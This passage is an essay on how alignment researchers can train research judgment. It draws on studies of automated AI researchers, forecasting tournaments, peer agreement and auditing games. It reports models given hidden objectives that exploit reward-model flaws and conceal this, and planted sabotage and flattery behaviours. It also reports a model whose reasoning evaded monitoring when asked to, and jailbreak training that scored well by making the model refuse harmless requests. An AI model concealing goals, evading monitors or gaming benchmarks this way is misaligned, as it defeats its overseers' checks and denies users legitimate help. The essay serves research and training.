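Others are more hopeful, because current models already misbehave in ways that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Public benchmarks exist for all ten, so a researcher can see whether a method helps by training a small model for half an hour and running the benchmarks.

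Both sides have a point, and which is closer to right depends largely on whether future systems will fail in similar ways to present ones. Chen and colleagues accept that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare, and that others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Working with present models gives researchers good practice at fixing known problems, but much less at noticing problems that nobody has thought to measure.

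### Experienced researchers' ideas put to the test

Chen and colleagues used their benchmarks to test ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers chose the failure they felt most confident they could reduce and had up to eight hours to propose a training method. Chen and colleagues then tested the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures, on small models.

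The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed:

*share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)*

Chen and colleagues combined the scores on the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions also scored zero.

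Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports scores for 30 ideas that researchers proposed for mitigating seven alignment failures. For three of the failures, none of the ten ideas scored above zero. The scoring was strict, so some of the ten may still have been useful, but the researchers had picked problems they expected to be able to solve. The six ideas for deception closed 20% of the gap on average, and the best one did far better.

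AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw each method's score, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison of people and AI.

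Much of the agents' advantage may have come from the feedback. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents one of the researchers' ideas to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own in 30 others. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. The starting idea may not matter much when feedback arrives this quickly, but a researcher choosing a two-year project has far fewer chances to recover from a bad start.

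### When quick feedback misleads

Chen and colleagues also showed that quick, accurate scores can be misleading. Three teams of agents trained a small model to resist jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Each team saw its score on only one benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues tried each team's winning method on three other benchmarks, it made almost no difference on average.

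On two of the benchmarks, the easiest way to score well was to make the model refuse harmless requests too. On one of them, methods that did this closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed a check for excessive refusals. Without that check, a team would have quickly and repeatedly received higher scores for models that refused harmless requests. Hogarth calls this a wicked environment, although here the researchers could fix it by adding another test.

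Using several benchmarks at once worked better. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the method with the highest score was not always the most effective. In an automated audit of deception, where an AI auditor tries to provoke dishonesty over several turns, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for dishonesty. The top method lowered this to 5.7, while one from the middle of the rankings lowered it to 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for this failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels off.

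### From one generation of models to the next

Some lessons carry over to larger models. Chen and colleagues applied the methods that agents had found on small models to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements on the unseen benchmarks held up. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards, so the result is limited evidence about the most capable systems.

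They also asked a weaker Claude model to improve an early version of a stronger one. In about 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score in automated audits, while the released version had closed 72%. This is encouraging for people who hope each generation can help align the next, but the weaker model could test every idea on the stronger one, so the result is weak evidence about methods that nobody can test on their eventual target.

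*Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026), an AI-generated news report from gentic.news, describes an earlier experiment that apparently went less well. Claude agents developed a method on small open models, where it worked very well, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in one of Anthropic's production models.

Methods that worked on earlier models can also become less effective on new ones. For example, researchers can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to the new model's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.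 The model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

A researcher who predicts how easy a new model will be to monitor can check the prediction when the model comes out. This is feedback on a strategic judgment, and new models now come out often enough for researchers to get some of it. But a few correct predictions don't guarantee that the next will be correct, since a later model may differ in a way that the earlier ones did not.

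### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

Choosing alignment projects also requires a view of how quickly AI will improve. A method that takes five years to develop is little use if the systems it targets arrive in two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in several fields, to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

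The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
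| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four outcomes happening if the outcomes had been independent. But the same advances in AI helped with all four, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four.

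The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may not mean that they understood the field better. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected direct air capture plants to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

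Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend. A researcher who feels sure that progress is about to slow down therefore has reason to doubt that feeling.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe by 2100 was. A good record on settled questions is still evidence of forecasting skill, but in this tournament it did not favour either side of the argument about long-term risk.

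### Asking other alignment researchers

When there is no outcome to check, researchers mostly ask one another for their opinions. The ten researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each set of three AI-written proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

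Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two in the other pair, so agreement could not rise just because partners had talked each other round. A simple formula turns the agreement rate into the correlation *r* between two researchers' scores:

*agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π*

If *r* is 0, two researchers agree half the time, and if it is 1, they always agree.

| Judgments | Agreement | Implied correlation |
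|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 0.09 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | −0.03 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 0.28 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 0.54 |
| Pairs selected for the final benchmark | 77% | 0.75 |

The formula assumes that the two researchers' scores follow a joint bell curve and that the pairs of proposals were chosen at random. The second assumption is clearly false for the last row. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which is more than twice the standard deviation of about 0.9. Two researchers whose scores correlated at only 0.44 would still agree on roughly 77% of pairs that far apart. The 0.75 therefore overstates how much researchers agree in general.

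Overall agreement was slightly lower after discussion. It rose to 68% among strongly confident researchers, but that figure comes from only 58 comparisons, and one researcher supplied the judgments for 30 of them. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 80%, which corresponds to correlations between 0.19 and 0.81.

A correlation of 0.09 would make one colleague's opinion almost useless as feedback. Averaging many opinions helps, and if the average of *k* people's scores is to be reliable, the standard formula is:

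*reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

A researcher would need about 40 colleagues to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation is 0.09, but only four if it is 0.54. Both estimates hold only if colleagues make independent mistakes.

### Why did they agree so little?

The proposals may have been too alike. The same AI model wrote them all, a screening process removed the weaker ones, and 72% of the researchers' scores were either 2 or 3. Such a restricted range also lowers correlations between practice and performance. But before discussion, researchers agreed no more often about proposals on different questions than about proposals on the same question. Agreement was also around 50% in a separate comparison that included human-written proposals, although those researchers did not discuss their scores.

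More experienced researchers might agree more, but the study had no senior group for comparison. Some of the ten were also judging work outside their own area. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post estimated that they had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal. Colleagues who know the area and spend an afternoon on a proposal should do better than 53%, though nobody knows by how much. The result is a good reason not to rely on one person's quick opinion.

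AI models are not yet a good substitute for other researchers. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the selected pairs, compared with 77% for other researchers. All the other models scored so close to 50% that they could have been guessing. Unlike the researchers, the models could not discuss their answers, and 92 pairs are too few to rank the models precisely.

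Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know about earlier work. A colleague can correct either problem on the spot. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements.

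Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. One researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. He told her, "if you think A is nicer, I respect that", and both kept their original rankings.

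## How could alignment researchers train their judgment?

In *Deliberate practice for research*, an alignment researcher asked LessWrong how deliberate practice, which works for chess and the piano, could work for a job with such slow feedback. One idea was to practise components of the job, such as solving textbook physics problems or writing a post every week to get quick comments. The researcher thought physics problems would probably help a little, but doubted they were worth the time.

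When the same question appeared on another forum, one commenter shared this doubt and advised starting with a detailed picture of the goal, then working backwards to something one can do now. This is a sensible way to choose what to practise, but it doesn't provide feedback.

A more practical answer on LessWrong was to read a paper's abstract, try to answer its question yourself, and then compare your attempt with what the researchers did. This gives feedback the same day. But journals publish more successes than failures, so someone who practises this way will rarely see what a bad project looks like at the start.

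### Predicting a mentor's answer

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models and mentors new researchers, compares research taste to a neural network that needs many training examples. Projects supply very few, so he suggests getting more from a mentor. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the trainee predicts what the mentor will say and why. If the prediction is wrong, the trainee finds out what the mentor noticed, then restates the mentor's reasoning and asks the mentor what is missing.

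Chris Olah recommends something similar in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The trainee lists research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they disagree about. A trainee who brings five ideas a week would get about 250 ratings a year, but might finish only two projects in that time.

Some evidence suggests trainees would learn from this. ShadowBox brought Marines' choices closer to an expert panel's, and people in the lens-model experiments learned more from explanations of the cues than from outcomes. Both results suggest that the mentor's reasons matter more than the rating.

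Learning to match a mentor's judgments helps more when the mentor is right more often. Suppose a trainee starts by guessing which of two projects is better, and so is right 50% of the time, and after a year agrees with the mentor 90% of the time. If the mentor is right 60% of the time, and the trainee is no more likely to disagree when the mentor is wrong, the trainee will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. If the mentor is right 80% of the time, the trainee will be right 74% of the time. The trainee imitates both mentors equally well, but gains 24 percentage points from the second, three times the 8 points gained from the first.

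Some successful researchers advise against following mentors at all. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who thinks he made most of his mistakes when he listened to respected mentors' criticisms, and did much of his best work on ideas that others had called useless. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since nobody asks for advice from people who ignored their mentors and failed. A trainee can write down two predictions, one of the mentor's answer and one of the actual result, and learn over time when to overrule the mentor.

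Olah also suggests watching what happens when other people try ideas you have had. This gives feedback on the idea itself without the work of testing it. A researcher may have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, so other teams will probably test some of the rest. But the researcher needs to have written down what they expected, and will hear mostly about the ideas that worked. Like the funding panel that saw only its own grants, they could easily conclude that their ideas are better than they are.

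### Physics puzzles and nested feedback loops

Raemon, who works on LessWrong's software, has tried to train judgment on problems with clear answers. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, he recalls that a colleague wanted alignment researchers to first prove themselves in a subject like physics or materials science. Many people objected that they couldn't spare months or years for this, so Raemon looked for a quicker version.

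His method, which he describes in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, has three feedback loops, each slower than the one inside it:

1. **Solve a puzzle**, aiming to be 95% sure of the answer. Then work out how you could have solved it better, and choose another.
2. **Check whether you are getting better at the puzzles.**
3. **Check whether you are getting better at your job**, and look for exercises that are closer to it.

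The puzzles come from *Thinking Physics*, a textbook of multiple-choice questions that need little mathematics. One is whether a hole in a metal plate gets bigger, gets smaller or stays the same size when you heat the plate.

In *Exercise solve thinking physics*, Raemon recommends working on a problem alone for 20 minutes, then with a friend for 20, and then spending another 20 discussing how you both approached it. You also write down a probability for every answer. Suppose the problem is whether a hole in a metal plate gets bigger or smaller when the plate is heated. It gets bigger, because heat stretches the whole plate in proportion, like enlarging a photograph. Someone who thought the metal would expand into the hole might conclude that they had pictured only the edge of the hole, and resolve to picture the next problem in at least two ways.

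After two weeks Raemon thought he had improved significantly, but he got one of his five final test questions wrong when he had aimed to get them all right. Five questions are too few to show much. Someone who is right 95% of the time would miss at least one question on 23% of such tests, and someone who is right 80% of the time would get all five right on 33% of them. He also doesn't report taking a similar test before he started.

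A bigger problem is transfer. People who practise demanding mental tasks mostly get better at those tasks, and Raemon called psychologists' disappointment with general transfer "actually pretty compelling evidence". He still expects people to carry over particular habits, such as noticing that they are confused or thinking of more than one explanation, though he never expected learning Latin to help with mathematics. He compares these habits to arithmetic, which is useful in many jobs if you also learn to notice when a problem needs it.

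The experiments on teaching the law of large numbers give this idea some support, because students did use the rule on unfamiliar subjects. But that rule is much more precise than "notice when you are confused", and it is easier to tell whether someone has applied it correctly. After having someone review the research on transfer, Raemon conceded that there are few good experiments on the kind of training he has in mind, and that suitable ones would be expensive.

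His own experience is mixed. At the time of the dialogue, he had been trying for about four years to get better at the video game *Downwell* and hadn't noticeably improved. He had become a better programmer, but he had also started working in pairs with skilled colleagues and using ChatGPT.

The outermost loop matters most, and it relies on Raemon's impression of his own work. He has tried to make it more objective with predictions. For example, he once gave himself a 10% chance of still advising colleagues, six months later, to make several plans and pick the best. When the six months were up, he had given that advice several times in the previous week. The habit had lasted, but the prediction didn't test whether anyone's plans were better.

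Another objection is that a puzzle comes with its question already written. One commenter gave the example of Darwin, who boarded the *Beagle* believing that species never changed. Practice on puzzles would hardly have prompted him to question this, and a demand for quick feedback might have made him drop a confusing problem too soon. Raemon replied that researchers already drift towards work that is easy to measure, and that he wants to help them get some feedback on harder problems. The objection is strong for choosing a research problem but weaker for interpreting an experiment, where the question is usually clear and the researcher often needs a second explanation.

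### Finding what someone has planted

Researchers can also practise on AI models with a known problem. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, several teams identified the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed.

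This is much closer to alignment research than a physics puzzle is. The teams had to notice a problem that nobody had described to them, yet the organisers could tell them at the end whether they were right.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that nobody can play the same auditing game twice and that there are too few expert auditors for a statistically meaningful study. Anthropic therefore tested AI agents on the game. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it had fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. People fix on early hypotheses too, so a coach could require trainees to write down a second explanation before they test the first.

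Trainees would need a supply of new exercises. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models, and a trainee who has found the flattery in one will know what to look for in the others, so the collection gives a person only 14 distinct exercises. If the organiser saves six for a final test, eight are left for practice.

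How hard a behaviour is to find depends heavily on how someone planted it. With the best tool, an AI investigator succeeded in 83% to 87% of attempts when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour. The investigator had ten guesses per attempt. An exercise for people should probably allow only one or two, since an auditor who reports ten possible problems leaves a colleague to work out which is real.

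Some tools turned up good evidence that the investigator then ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into the right hypothesis. Trainees might benefit most from practising how to interpret evidence. A coach could give them all the same evidence and compare their explanations.

A technique that works on one planted problem may fail on another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the original game using a different base model. One technique, having the model complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely, revealed something about the hidden objective in 11.4% of samples from the original model but almost never worked on the copy. Someone who had practised only on the original could have learned to rely on this technique without getting better at investigating.

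Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that both showed a planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, but the other kept repeating itself. Trainees who practised on models like the second might learn to look for the damage, which a naturally occurring problem may not cause.

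But damage to the model doesn't always make the exercise easier. Across 19 models, Wang and colleagues found that one tool for reading a model's internal predictions worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Finding a planted problem may therefore be easier or harder than finding a natural one, so an auditor's score on the exercise is only a rough guide to how well they would do at work.

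A good set of exercises should include some models with no planted problem. If every model in a course has one, trainees will learn that there is always something to find. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an AI agent examined five models, three of which were saboteurs. They found all three and did not accuse either of the others. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, but it did check for false alarms. A realistic proportion of models with planted problems is hard to choose, because nobody knows how many released models have serious problems that auditors missed.

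These studies tested whether people or AI agents could find planted problems, not whether people improve with practice. The original game did produce methods that Anthropic later used to audit its own models. A trial could easily measure the effect of practice by having people investigate eight of the models, then comparing their results with those of beginners on the remaining six.

### Ranking research proposals

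ShadowBox, in which trainees compare their rankings and reasons with those of an expert panel, could also be adapted to research proposals. Baig and colleagues have already worked out much of a suitable procedure. The researchers in their study gave each proposal an overall score and also scored its general idea and its approach separately. Separate scores would help trainees see whether they had misjudged the question or the method.

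The example below uses a real result from Chen and colleagues' experiments with AI agents, but the trainee and the panel are imaginary. The trainee reads that a new training method makes a small model much better at resisting jailbreaks, and that it closes 69% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark. There are three proposals for the next week's work:

- **Proposal A:** improve the method further on the same benchmark.
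- **Proposal B:** check whether the model now refuses harmless requests.
- **Proposal C:** try the method on three other benchmarks.

The trainee ranks them A, C, B. The trainee writes that the method is improving quickly and that 31% of the gap remains, and gives a 70% chance that the method will clearly help on the other benchmarks.

The panel's ranking is C, B, A. Most members point out that one benchmark covers only some kinds of jailbreak, so the model may have learned to recognise only those. A minority would start with B, because a model can easily get a high score by refusing everything and the check is quick. The trainee compares these reasons with his or her own and writes, "I never asked what else could have produced the 69%." That question will be useful in later cases, including those that have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

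The trainee then learns that, in the real experiment, the winning methods made almost no difference on average to the other benchmarks. Proposal C would have revealed this within days, while A could have produced a week of misleading progress. The trainee's 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.08.

Knowing the result also protects trainees from a panel that is wrong. Suppose the panel had given the method an 80% chance of helping on the other benchmarks, while a second trainee had disagreed with all the experts and given it 30%. If the method then failed to help, the panel would score 1.28 and the trainee 0.18, where lower is better. The organiser should therefore keep separate records of how often trainees agree with the panel and how often they are right. If the panel's forecasts are no better than the trainees' after fifty cases,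 the organiser needs a new panel. Anyone who has already read the paper, including panel members, should skip that case.

Baig and colleagues' collection of proposals would not work for this, because it records which proposals researchers preferred rather than which ones succeeded. Published papers report results, but mostly good ones, and well-read trainees will remember them. Citation counts are easy to collect, but *TastyBench*, a test of research taste in AI models, suggests that they may be a flawed measure of good research. A paper may get hundreds of citations because its subject is fashionable.

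A research group's own archive would be a better source of practice cases, as long as it includes abandoned projects. Automated research could supply many more. Chen and colleagues' agents tried enough methods to create thousands of questions about which of two methods scored higher. These questions would be good practice for small decisions with quick results, but even a large group might have only a few dozen cases of choosing between year-long projects.

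### A trial of judgment training

Raemon has sketched a test of his own training method. A large group would spend a few months on hard problems from several very different fields, with each person taking the fields in a random order. If the training improves general skill, people who reach a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who started with it. He would also compare participants with a group that did not take the programme. The design is efficient because every participant gets the training. But people might do better later simply because they were used to this kind of exercise, and the test would not measure whether their research had improved.

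A trial for alignment researchers could randomly assign half of its participants to ten weeks of ranking proposals. The other half, an active control group, would spend the same number of hours with the same mentors, reading about the same cases and discussing the results, but would not make predictions or compare rankings with a panel's. Both groups would learn much the same facts, so a difference between them would be good evidence that the practice itself had helped.

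The final test should come about six months later and use decisions that nobody in the trial has seen. The safest source is experiments that research groups are about to run, because no one can have read the results. Participants would predict which of two methods will work better, without help from colleagues or AI, and the organiser would score their predictions against the results. Some questions should cover topics that were not in the course, to test whether the training transfers.

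The number of people needed depends partly on the length of the test. Suppose the control group chooses correctly 60% of the time and training raises this to 63%. Suppose also that people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is a variance of 25. Luck adds more variance, equal to 60 × 40 ÷ the number of decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

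*people per group = 15.7 × total variance ÷ (difference between the groups)²*

If each person makes 40 decisions, luck adds 60 to the variance, for a total variance of 85. The trial then needs 15.7 × 85 ÷ 9, or about 150 people per group.

| Decisions per person | Standard deviation of scores (percentage points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 | about 460 |
| 40 | 9.2 | about 150 |
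| 100 | 7.0 | about 85 |

In the 40-decision test, a difference of 3 percentage points is 0.33 standard deviations, slightly more than the average effect of courses on cognitive bias. If one person in six drops out before the final test, the organiser will have to recruit about 360 people. That is a lot for a small field, so several training programmes would probably have to run the trial together over a few years. A pilot with 20 people per group could show whether participants finish the course, but the 95% confidence interval around a 3-point difference would run from about −3 to 9 points.

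The organiser could also follow participants' own projects to see whether the training helped with bigger choices. If 300 people each finished two projects in three years, there would be 600 projects to compare. Independent teams could try to repeat each project's main result, and the organiser could count how many held up. But if about 60% held up in the control group, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more.
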